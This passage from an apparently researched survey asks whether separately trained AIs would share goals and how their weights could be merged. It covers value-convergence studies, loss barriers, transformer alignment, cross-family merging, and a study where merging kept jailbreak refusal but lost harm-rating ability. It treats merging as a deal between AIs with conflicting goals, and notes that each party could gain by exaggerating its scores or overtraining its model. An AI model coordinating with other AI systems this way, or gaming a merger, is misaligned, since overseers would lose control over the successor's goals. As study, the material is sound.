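Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though no single ranking contains a cycle. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But Chawla and colleagues haven't confirmed the separate rankings by looking inside the models. Similar mixtures also appeared in questions about city populations, where they probably reflect confusion.

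If each model has internal conflicts, a negotiated compromise between two models would first have to settle them. Researchers have also found pairs of models whose overall rankings agreed while some of the underlying rankings conflicted.

### Comparing assistants from rival developers

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found near-perfect agreement among five American and five Chinese models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, with each option expressing one of ten basic values, such as security or achievement. The correlation between how often two models chose each value was at least 0.99 for every pair, whereas for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

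This comparison exaggerates how much more alike the models are than people. Each person answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered 75,000, so chance had far more effect on the human results. The average person's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models', which suggests that some options were better advice. Two models' ten averages can also match even if they disagree on many individual questions.

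To find disagreements between models, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a demand for a confident sales pitch that leaves out the caveats. They gave these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 220,000 cases, at least one of the 66 possible pairs of models differed significantly, and in over 70,000 cases most of the models diverged. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency.

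The two studies are compatible, because models can agree on average and still differ when values conflict. A merger would mostly have to settle those conflicts. Even models from the same developer can disagree. When Chawla and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma models whom a runaway car should hit, the models' overall rankings correlated at only 0.06.

### Why the models resemble each other

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that utilities converge because models learn from overlapping pre-training data. Huang and colleagues credit the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It follows Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through that later training and reports that fine-tuning on example answers generally sets the values the models express, and that further training on people's preferences rarely changes those values.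 Developers who fine-tune on similar examples may therefore get models with similar values.

Models also agree on some questions that have many equally valid answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports how 105 models answered such questions. On one question, 95% of all answers were "oak". No fact about the world makes oak the right answer, so the agreement must come from the text the models learned from, the way developers trained them, or both. Heavily trained assistants from the major labs were the most alike, and models with little training after the base stage, or with a distinctive persona, differed most.

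This similarity seems to be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and people chose to highlight. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, and two from 2026 had 0.178. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival labs, reached 0.203, about five times the score for two human readers. But no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did, so the models weren't converging on what people find important.

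Today's assistants are a poor sample for predicting whether AIs in general would share goals, because their developers all want a helpful product that avoids obvious harm and train for it in similar ways. If two rival governments trained AIs to serve opposing interests, those AIs might have much less in common.

### From shared facts to shared goals

Two AIs could have identical world models and still have different goals. An AI that maximizes expected utility needs both a probability and a utility for each outcome. It gets the probabilities by learning about the world, but the utilities are separate and can change without any change in its beliefs.

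Suppose two AIs agree that plan 1 has an 80% chance of bringing about some outcome and plan 2 has a 30% chance. The first AI assigns the outcome a utility of 1, the second assigns it −1, and both assign 0 to its absence. For the first AI, the plans have expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.3, so it picks plan 1. For the second, they have expected utilities of −0.8 and −0.3, so it picks plan 2. The AIs choose differently because their utilities differ, and more accurate forecasts would make each better at opposing the other without resolving the disagreement.

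Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence doesn't fill this gap, because their proof concerns how often events occur together, not which events are worth bringing about. Models learn a great deal about human values from text, but they can know about a value without holding it. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the option that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time, including for values they rarely favored.

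If there are moral facts, a capable enough AI might discover them along with the facts of physics. This would produce shared goals only if training revealed the moral facts and knowing them motivated the AI. Similar activations are no evidence that this knowledge would motivate an AI, and little evidence that moral facts exist or that training would reveal them.

If two AIs' goals had converged on the same outcomes, the two AIs could merge without the bargaining that Dai's proposal requires, because a weighted average of two identical utility functions is the same function whatever the weights. They would still need to check that the successor had the goal they shared.

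Even if the parents had different goals, a shared world model would help them translate more easily between their internal representations and predict more reliably how a proposed successor would treat each of them. If they also made the same predictions, their weights in Critch's scheme would stay fixed. But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples could make identical predictions of how many of each a plan would produce, and still have to bargain over which plan to choose.

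## Aligning the weights of two separately trained transformers

Two AIs that had agreed to merge might want a single network that takes no more compute to run than either of them. If they share an architecture, averaging their weights would produce one. But a plain average can fail even when the original networks behave identically, as it did for the two networks with swapped units. So researchers have looked for ways to rearrange one network, without changing what it computes, until its weights line up with the other's. This works well for small transformers that learned the same task from different random starts, and partly works for language models with about 7 billion weights.

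### Measuring the barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete lists of weights in two networks, and let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. The loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

where λ is A's share of the average. If A's loss is 0.3, B's is 0.5 and their equal average has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 1.7. Two networks are "linearly mode connected" if their losses are similar and the barrier between them is about zero. (A "mode" here is one of the many good solutions that training can reach.)

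For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over many examples. A barrier of 1 means that this probability typically falls to about 37% of its value in the parent models, and a barrier of 4 means that it falls to about 2%.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering units could remove the barrier between almost any two separately trained networks. It is enough for units in the same position to perform similar functions after the reordering; the networks don't have to be exact rearrangements of each other.

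### Git Re-Basin

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) provided the first strong evidence. They trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, reordered the units of one, and found no loss barrier between its weights and the other's. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orders, too many to try them all.

One of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs the units that respond most alike. This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. Another method, weight matching, needs no data and pairs units with similar weights. This problem is harder because reordering one layer changes which units match in the next, and finding the best solution for all layers at once is NP-hard. Ainsworth and colleagues solve one layer exactly while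 holding the others fixed, and repeat this across layers until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Git Re-Basin needed very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 with 32 times its usual width and roughly a thousand times as many weights. A barrier also remained between networks trained on ImageNet. According to Song and Zheng, one reason barriers can remain after good matching is that the averaged network's activations may be distributed differently from those of its parents. Rescaling the activations afterward reduces the barrier.

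Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering of neurons can connect. Ordinary training didn't produce this pair, so they concluded that connectivity comes from the training method and not from the architecture alone. An AI that had deliberately modified its own weights might therefore be harder to merge than one whose weights came only from training.

Merging more than two networks is harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only pairwise connections. Reordering network A to connect it to network B may leave a barrier between A and a third network, C, although barriers among three networks did shrink as the networks got wider.

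### The extra symmetries of a transformer

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that reordering units was not enough to align two transformers. Other changes to a transformer's weights also leave its output the same, and using them removed much more of the loss barrier between the models.

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, a small network with one layer of hidden units. These units can be reordered as in any other network.

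Each layer also contains several attention heads. Each head selects relevant tokens independently, and the layer sums their outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. A head can also be split into weaker copies that supply, for instance, 30% and 70% of its output. Theus and colleagues include such splits in their theory, but the matching procedure in their main experiments only reorders the heads. Many sets of weight matrices inside a head give the same result, so the researchers compare the products of those matrices, which fully determine what the head does.

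The most important addition is a rotation of the residual stream. Most transformers normalize this list of numbers before each block reads it. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the list by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. So if every matrix that writes to the stream applies a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it reverses that rotation, the network's output stays the same. All the layers must use the same rotation because they share one stream. Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, but simple changes to the neighboring weights convert it to RMSNorm.

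A rotation is far more flexible than a reordering. For a stream of 512 numbers, it has 130,816 independent angles, and each can take any value. It can also match one number in A's stream to a mixture of numbers in B's, which is how units usually corresponded in the stitching experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues.

### Weight matching and learned matching

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to transformers. It uses only the two sets of weights:

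1. Collect the matrices in each network that read from or write to the residual stream. Call them R_A and R_B, and find the rotation O that minimizes ‖R_A − R_B·O‖². This step has an exact solution.
2. In each layer, measure how much every head in A differs from every head in B, and choose the pairing with the smallest total difference.
3. In each layer, pair the feed-forward units whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike.
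4. Repeat, since each choice affects the others. For the vision transformers, five rounds were enough.

Weight matching makes the two networks' weights similar without checking whether the average works. Learned matching starts from its result and trains the rearrangement itself:

1. Apply the current rotation and reorderings to B, which leaves B's output unchanged.
2. Pick a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and average A with the rearranged B.
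3. Measure the averaged network's loss on a batch of training examples.
4. Adjust the rotation and the reorderings to reduce that loss.

A reordering can't change by a small amount, so the procedure adjusts a table of real numbers and rounds it to the nearest valid reordering at each step. Matching changes how A and B line up without changing what either model computes. It also takes far fewer passes through the data than training the models. The vision transformers took 150 passes to train and five to match, and the language models took five to train and a quarter of a pass to match.

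Learned matching needs a good starting point. With one, the barrier between vision transformers disappeared within one or two passes through the data, whereas some barrier remained after 15 passes without one.

### Results for small transformers

The vision transformers had six layers and were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The language models were smaller, six-layer versions of GPT-2 trained on a collection of books. The table shows the loss barrier for each method.

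| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with a reordering of the residual stream instead of a rotation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For GPT-2, plain averaging cut the probability of the correct next token to about 1% of what the parent models gave. Averaging after learned matching raised this to about 66%, but the averaged model was still clearly worse than either parent.

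The rotation accounts for most of the difference between weight matching and learned matching. Training left the pairings of heads and feed-forward units essentially unchanged and made mostly small corrections to the rotation. Better ways to calculate the rotation from the weights alone might therefore make learned matching unnecessary.

Theus and colleagues also joined vision transformers of different widths, one with a stream of 256 numbers and one with 512. A rectangular version of the rotation can place the narrow stream inside the wide one without changing what the smaller model computes. But the loss rose noticeably for averages near the smaller model, and they found a path without a barrier only by shifting the averages toward the larger one. An average that is mostly the larger model may work well only because the larger model does, so this is weak evidence that the smaller one contributed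 much.

The two models in each same-width pair had the same design, data and task, and differed mainly in their random initializations. Theus and colleagues list aligning models trained on different tasks as future work.

### Billions of weights and different training data

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended learned matching to much larger models, including some pairs trained on different data. They rearranged both networks instead of only one. They proved that this adds no averages beyond those possible by rearranging one network, but it makes good ones easier to find.

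| Pair | Difference in training data | Barrier, plain averaging | Barrier, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | Full or deduplicated text collection | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Full or deduplicated text collection | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion weights | Educational web pages or a broad mixture | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | Not specified | 8.10 | 1.53 |

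The Hugging Face pair is the most relevant to rival developers, because its two models learned from different text collections. But one organization trained both models, using the same design and the same amount of text. OLMo's much higher barrier shows that size alone doesn't determine whether two models can be averaged. Li and Shen suggest that data, initialization and the course of training also matter.

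These barriers probably make the averages look better than they are. Li and Shen trained the matching on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset and measured the barrier on held-out articles from the same dataset. For the largest Pythia pair, the parents had perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0, and the equal average had 15.7. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) But an average containing 90% of one parent had a perplexity of 9.7, much better than either parent, probably because the matching could tune the averages to Wikipedia text but, by design, couldn't change the parents. The equal average's loss is about 0.18 higher than the parents' but about 0.48 higher than that of the 90% average.

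Tests of other abilities were much less encouraging. For the Pythia models with 1 billion weights, the barrier after matching was only 0.23, but the averaged model was much worse at answering questions than the two models it was made from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Plain average | Average after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.9 | 35.5 | 64.4 |
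| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.7 | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 71.0 | 54.4 | 56.4 |

PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%. Li and Shen attribute the lost abilities partly to their small training budget, and more text or training on such questions might help. But if a merged model can lose abilities that both parents share even when the loss barrier between them is low, it could also lose a disposition they share.

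### When an average behaves like an ensemble

Matching makes averaging work by lining up units that have the same function. Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that averaging can also work for a different reason. When networks were wide enough, averaging them without reordering their units preserved nearly all of their accuracy. For a VGG-11 (a convolutional network) at 16 times its usual width, plain averaging lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, whereas averaging after weight matching lowered it by 7.0.

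Their explanation is that the two computations pass through the same network without interfering. Suppose a layer in A produces activations a and the same layer in B produces b, and let W_A and W_B be the weights of the next layer. In the averaged network, the next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a + b) = ¼(W_A·a + W_B·b + W_A·b + W_B·a)

The last two terms are interference, since they apply one network's weights to the other's activations. In very wide networks they are close to zero, which leaves a quarter of the sum of what A and B would each have computed. The signal gets weaker with every layer, but multiplying the final outputs by a constant corrects this without changing which answer ranks first. The averaged network then gives the same answers as an ensemble of A and B.

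When the average is unequal, the imbalance between the parents compounds with each layer. If A's share is λ and there are L layers, the parents' influence on the output is in the ratio λ^L to (1 − λ)^L. In a ten-layer network, a 60:40 average gives A about 58 times as much influence as B. Two parties who negotiated a 60:40 split of the weights could end up with a successor over which one of them has almost no influence.

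Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, looked for reorderings that reduce the interference, so that the networks don't need to be so wide. Two VGG-11 networks of ordinary width had a mean accuracy of 86.7% on CIFAR-10. Merging them by plain averaging gave 60.9%, weight matching gave 80.4%, and the new method gave 87.1%.

They then merged a network trained to sort images into the first five CIFAR-10 categories with one trained on the last five. Both used the same five outputs, so the first output meant "airplane" in one network and "dog" in the other. Here they added the weights instead of averaging them, which stops the signal from weakening. With ResNet-20 networks 16 times the usual width, the merged network got 83.3% of all the images right, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two parents. Weight matching did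 worse than plain averaging in every such test, presumably because it paired units that did different jobs.

This is the best evidence so far that one set of weights can hold two different functions. The parents' functions didn't conflict, however, because each image belonged to only one parent's task. The experiments used only image classifiers, and the paper leaves language models and transformers to future work.

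Mixing a small amount of one network's weights into another can help even when there is a barrier midway between them. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found in *BUMP* that accuracy peaks near the two ends of the line between matched networks and falls toward the middle. In ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width, mixing in 10% of the other network raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the improvement depends on what the other network learned. However, the gain is tiny, and the mixed network's outputs were very nearly a constant multiple of the closer parent's.

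### How training choices affect merging

Developers could try to make matching unnecessary by giving every unit a fixed role from the start. One approach is to freeze a few randomly chosen weights at set values and use the same frozen weights in every training run. The units are then no longer interchangeable, and separate runs may learn the same feature in the same unit. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) calls this property neuron identifiability and shows that it can allow networks to be merged without alignment.

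Breaking the symmetry mathematically may not be enough, because real data are highly redundant. For example, if the design disconnects a unit from one pixel but neighboring pixels nearly always have the same brightness, the unit can still learn almost any feature that the others can. Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a unit's weights must be for it to learn a given feature. Training tends to favor small weights, so a feature ends up in the same unit in every training run only if other units would need noticeably larger weights to learn it. Rival developers could use this approach only if they agreed on the frozen weights before training.

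The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, also matters. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with two common optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which produced visibly different patterns in the weights. Curved paths with low loss could join the models, even across optimizers, but straight lines between them crossed a substantial barrier. The researchers didn't first rearrange the models to match, which might have helped. For a small two-layer network, though, they prove that every path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution must cross a barrier, while solutions from the same optimizer can be joined without one.

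Some barriers have no upper limit. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive examples in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. A single ReLU unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 in network A, but 100 and 0.01 in network B. Both networks compute the same function because the products of their weights are equal. Averaging them gives weights of 50.5 and 0.505, and an output about 25 times too large. The error grows without limit as B's weights become more unequal, though matching methods that include rescaling can correct the imbalance.

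Zhao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a barrier between two networks can indicate that they reach their answers differently. Language models with no linear connection between them generalized in different ways, and image models with no such connection relied on different attributes of the image. Two networks that behave alike for different reasons might therefore be hard to average.

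### Networks with opposed aims

Learned matching trains the average to reduce a particular loss, so the parties have to agree on what counts as a good result. Two AIs with conflicting goals would have to choose that loss together, and any loss that covered their conflict would settle it in advance. They could use a neutral task, such as predicting text, but then the choices they disagree about would have little effect on the matching. If the averaged model's loss rose by 5 on one token in every 10,000, the overall loss would rise by only 0.0005, which is too small to show up in any of the barriers in the tables above.

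We can learn little from the barrier about opposed networks, as a small example shows. Suppose networks A and B each have two hidden units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A subtracts the second from the first and outputs x, while B does the reverse and outputs −x. If a positive output means "buy" and a negative one means "sell", the two networks always make opposite trades. Their hidden units already match, so they need no rearrangement. Averaging the two networks' weights equally gives a network that outputs 0 for every input and never trades.

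If A's output, x, is taken as correct, the squared error is 4x² for B, x² for the average and 0 for A. The error falls steadily from B to A and never rises above the straight line between the two networks' errors, so the barrier is zero, even though the average's output matches neither network's. The networks still don't count as linearly mode connected, because that also requires similar losses, and networks with opposite outputs can't both have low error when A's output is the target.

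If the average behaved like an ensemble instead, the parent with the larger score margin would determine the output whenever the two disagreed. Suppose A scores "accept" 3 points above "refuse", and B scores "refuse" 2 points above "accept". Adding the scores leaves "accept" ahead by 1, so the merged network accepts. Each developer would then have a reason to train its model to give more extreme scores before the merger, just as each party to Dai's merger could gain by exaggerating how much it cares.

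## Merging weights across model sizes and families

Matching methods such as Theus and colleagues' rotation mostly assume that both networks have the same architecture, but models from rival developers usually have different ones. Three experiments from 2026 tried to merge language models despite such differences. One padded or cut the weights until they fit, one matched neurons that respond alike, and one trained a separate network to translate small weight updates. Each produced some merged models that scored higher than the model they started from, but in each case one model kept nearly all of its weights and the other supplied a small correction.

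### Padding and cutting weights to fit

The simplest approach needs no training or matching. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, used it on pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models of different sizes. In one version, they copy the smaller model's weights into matrices of the larger model's shape and fill the remaining positions with zeros. If the larger model has more layers, they also add layers of zeros to the smaller one, which contribute nothing to the residual stream.

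The expanded model should therefore compute nearly what the small one did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B (14 billion weights) answered 87.8% correctly before expansion and 88.0% after it. Fan and colleagues then took a weighted average with the larger model:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · expanded small model + λ · large model

The table shows what happened on GSM8K as they increased the share of Qwen2.5-32B.

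| Share of the 32B model (λ) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.6 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 45.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 90.1 |

Two models each solve about 90% of the problems, but an equal mix of them solves about 1%. This pattern resembles the loss barriers between unmatched networks, which makes sense because the method doesn't line up the two models' units. Fan and colleagues suggest that the limits of simple averaging may also limit more complex methods. Li and Shen's results give some reason to doubt this, since matching removed most of the barrier between large models of the same shape.

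In the main experiments, one parent contributed only 2% or 4% to each merge. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the 14B model scored 0.704 and the 32B model 0.742. The 0.753 given for the merge is the average of the best score on each benchmark from four different merges, two mostly 32B and two mostly 14B, so no single model scored that high. Choosing the best scores this way raises the average even when nothing has improved. If four equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the four on each benchmark would average about one point too high.

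The best actual merge was 98% 32B and 2% 14B. It scored 0.748, less than 0.006 above the 32B model, and the choice of ratio also relied on the benchmark scores. Merging a newer pair, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, gave a larger gain. The parents scored 0.743 and 0.747, and their best single merge scored 0.761. About a third of that gain came from one instruction-following test, where the score rose from 0.465 to 0.536. Adding 2% random noise to the model raised the same score to 0.482, so noise could explain roughly a quarter of the improvement on that test.

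The other version cuts the larger model down. It keeps the first rows and columns of each matrix that is too big and drops the layers beyond the smaller model's depth. The cut model performs very poorly on its own. Qwen2.5-32B, cut to the size of the 14B model, solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems. But when Fan and colleagues cut it to the size of Qwen2.5-3B and mixed 2% of the result into that model, the 3B model's GSM8K score rose from 65.7% to 70.3%.

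Random noise of the same size raised the score to 68.1%, producing about half of the gain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, noise produced less than a fifth of the gain, so the cut-down model probably contributes something. The merge also lowered the 3B model's score on one programming test from 43.9% to 36.7%.

The parent models in each pair were related, since they came from the same developer and model generation. The method also relies on the two models having matching parts with matching names.

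### Matching neurons that respond alike

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, look for corresponding neurons before they mix any weights. Their aim is to improve a small specialized model, the target, with weights from a source model that is usually larger. They run both models on about 2,000 texts and record the activations. Matching neuron i in the target to neuron j in the source then has a cost of

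cost = 1 − correlation between their activations

Two neurons that always rise and fall together have a cost of 0, and two unrelated neurons have a cost of 1.

A technique called optimal transport then finds the cheapest overall matching. It solves problems like shipping goods from warehouses to shops, where every warehouse must empty its stock and every shop must receive its order. Suppose the target has two neurons and the source has three. Each target neuron has half of the total to send, and each source neuron must receive a third. If target neuron 1 tracks source neuron a, target neuron 2 tracks c, and b correlates equally with both, the cheapest plan is this:

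| | Source a | Source b | Source c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

This table is called Q. In practice, Cui and colleagues add a term that spreads the plan out a little, which makes it less sensitive to noise. They solve the same kind of problem for whole layers, which gives a table P of how strongly each target layer corresponds to each source layer. The two models can therefore differ in both width and depth.

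For a weight matrix W_A in the target, the merged version is

W_merged = W_A + α · M ⊙ ( Σₘ Pₘ · Q_out · Wₘ · Q_inᵀ − W_A )

Here Wₘ is the corresponding matrix in layer m of the source. Q_inᵀ converts the target's activations into the source's format, Wₘ processes them, and Q_out converts the result back. This is like putting a stitching layer on each side of the source's matrix, except that the maps come from correlations and become a permanent part of the target's weights. M, applied entry by entry (⊙), restricts the change to the 128 most active neurons in each part of a layer. The mixing strength α sets how far the weights move. At α = 0.1, a selected weight is 90% original and 10% transported.

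A drawback of optimal transport is that it must assign each source neuron's full share to target neurons, even if none are similar. For example, a source neuron that tracks whether a person has consented might be spread over several loosely related neurons.

Cui and colleagues tested target models with about 1 billion weights. The table shows average scores on a 100-point scale before merging, after merging, and after further training the merged models on the specialty.

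| Target's specialty | Source | Before | Merged | Merged and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | Llama, 8B | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | Llama, 8B | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Cantonese | Chinese-tuned Llama, 8B | 25.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Thai | Llama, 8B | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| Finance | Qwen2.5, 7B | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Medicine | Llama, 8B | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 |

Merging alone raised most scores by a few points and left the targets' general abilities about the same. The best mixing strengths were between 0.05 and 0.15. Higher values lowered scores in several categories, which Cui and colleagues attribute to mismatched or noisy information from the source.

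The source model's larger size may contribute little to the gains. A 1B source is no bigger than the target, yet it gave an average Malay score of 45.9 after further training, compared with 46.5 for the 8B source and 46.9 for a 32B source. Some of the improvement must also come from the further training. Cui and colleagues report that merging first works better than training the target alone, but they rescale the scores within each domain, so their results don't show how large the advantage is.

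Most of these pairs combined two Llama models, whose weights may be related because Meta has said it made its 1B Llama 3.2 model partly by pruning an 8B one. The finance test combined models from different developers, putting weights from Alibaba's Qwen into a Llama model. Before further training, the Llama model gained five points on microeconomics and one point each on business ethics and accounting. Qwen also worked as a source for the Malay and Indonesian targets after they were trained further.

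### Translating an adapter

The third experiment used the least related parents. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) merge adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small add-on update that specializes a model for a task while its original weights stay frozen. Each update has the form

ΔW = B · A

where, in these experiments, A has only eight rows and B only eight columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. A reads eight numbers from the layer's input, and B determines how those eight numbers change the output.

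The method, HeteroFusion, carries what Qwen's adapters have learned over to an adapter for Llama:

1. Pair the two models' layers, counting back from the last, and pair parts that have the same role, such as the attention queries.
2. Cut the adapters into blocks and feed them to a transfer network. The network uses attention to find the Qwen blocks relevant to each Llama block, and filters out signals that look noisy or specific to one architecture.
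3. Add the network's output, a correction ΔB, to Llama's own B. Leave Llama's A unchanged.
4. Measure the corrected Llama model's loss on a small set of examples, and adjust the transfer network to reduce it.

The result is an ordinary Llama adapter that runs without Qwen or the transfer network. Chen and colleagues tested it on six information extraction tasks, such as finding the names of films or vehicles in text. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, penalizes both missed items and false ones.

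| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| FuseLLM, which trains Llama on other models' outputs | 63.2 |
| Llama trained directly on the same small set of examples | 67.6 |
| HeteroFusion, Qwen to Llama | 71.4 |
| A separate Llama adapter fully trained for each task | 78.4 |
| A separate Qwen adapter fully trained for each task | 84.4 |

HeteroFusion beat FuseLLM by about 8 points, but the comparison with direct training on the same examples is more informative. That comparison suggests that Qwen's adapters added about 4 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 14 points on one task to small losses on two others. The transfer network is trained on labeled examples, so it may have learned part of the tasks from those examples rather than from the adapters. Replacing Qwen's adapters with random numbers would show how much of the gain depends on them.

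The approach could also use adapters from two other developers at once. Llama averaged 71.3 with Qwen and Mistral adapters, and Qwen averaged 69.8 with Llama and Mistral adapters.

Keeping A fixed protects the host model. The correction can depend only on the eight numbers that Llama's adapter already uses at each point. If Qwen relies on a distinction that those numbers don't capture, ΔB can't add it at that point. The host's starting adapter also clearly affected the result. When Chen and colleagues started from an adapter for manufacturing terms, the merged model scored 83.0 on that task, compared with 77.5 when they started from an adapter for films. On five of the six tasks, the best host was the adapter already trained for that task.

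### A host and a small correction

| Study | Least related pair | What the second model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Two sizes of Qwen | 2% to 4% of the weighted average |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen 7B into Llama 1B | 5% to 15% of the weights of selected neurons |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 7B into Llama 8B | One of the two matrices in a small adapter |

This arrangement suits skill transfer, because a Llama model that is weak at finance can be given a small correction from Qwen and keep nearly everything else. It doesn't suit two parties who want equal influence over a successor, because an equal mix of weights collapsed in the Qwen experiments and the other two methods treat one model as the target from the start.

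The two parties would therefore have to agree on a host. They could build two merged models, with each parent hosting a correction from the other, but the two models might still disagree. They could also flip a coin to choose the host, much like the lotteries proposed for Dai's mergers.

Models with a common base don't need a host in this sense. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of the same name, describes how separate teams build expert models in different fields, then merge them into one that performs nearly as well as the experts. Such merging is better at preserving abilities than at improving them. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 publicly available versions of each of four Llama and Qwen base models. Only the oldest and simplest of six methods reliably beat both the base model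 and the best single version, and its average gain was generally below 1%.

Correcting a model's weights by even a few percent could affect its behavior if the correction pointed in the right direction, since fine-tuning often changes a model's dispositions a great deal with only small changes to its weights. The best evidence comes from merging models with different safety training.

### What merging does to safety training

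In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale. They trained another copy to refuse jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies, weighting both equally, using four standard methods. The table shows the results in percent for the simplest method and for DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the weight changes and resolves conflicts among the rest.

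| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Rating copy | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing copy | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the tendency to refuse but very little of the ability to rate harm. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably no longer gave usable ratings in many cases.

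The two copies' weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other. But the refusing copy's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, partly because it had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the rating copy. Averaging the two copies equally halves both sets of changes, so the refusing copy's changes remain four to five times larger.

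Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusing copy on only 9,000 examples. The plain average now refused 58.8% of jailbreaks but still rated only 10.5% of requests correctly. DARE-TIES did almost the opposite of what it had done before, rating 20.0% of requests correctly and refusing only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The merging method and the amount of training each parent received therefore both affect which disposition survives.

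A 50:50 merger can thus give the two models very unequal influence. If two developers agreed to average their models equally, either could gain influence by training its own copy for longer. Inspecting the merged network's parts would not show whether the agreement had worked. The merged models kept 49% to 65% of the attention heads that the rating copy needed, in the same positions, but those heads no longer performed their function.

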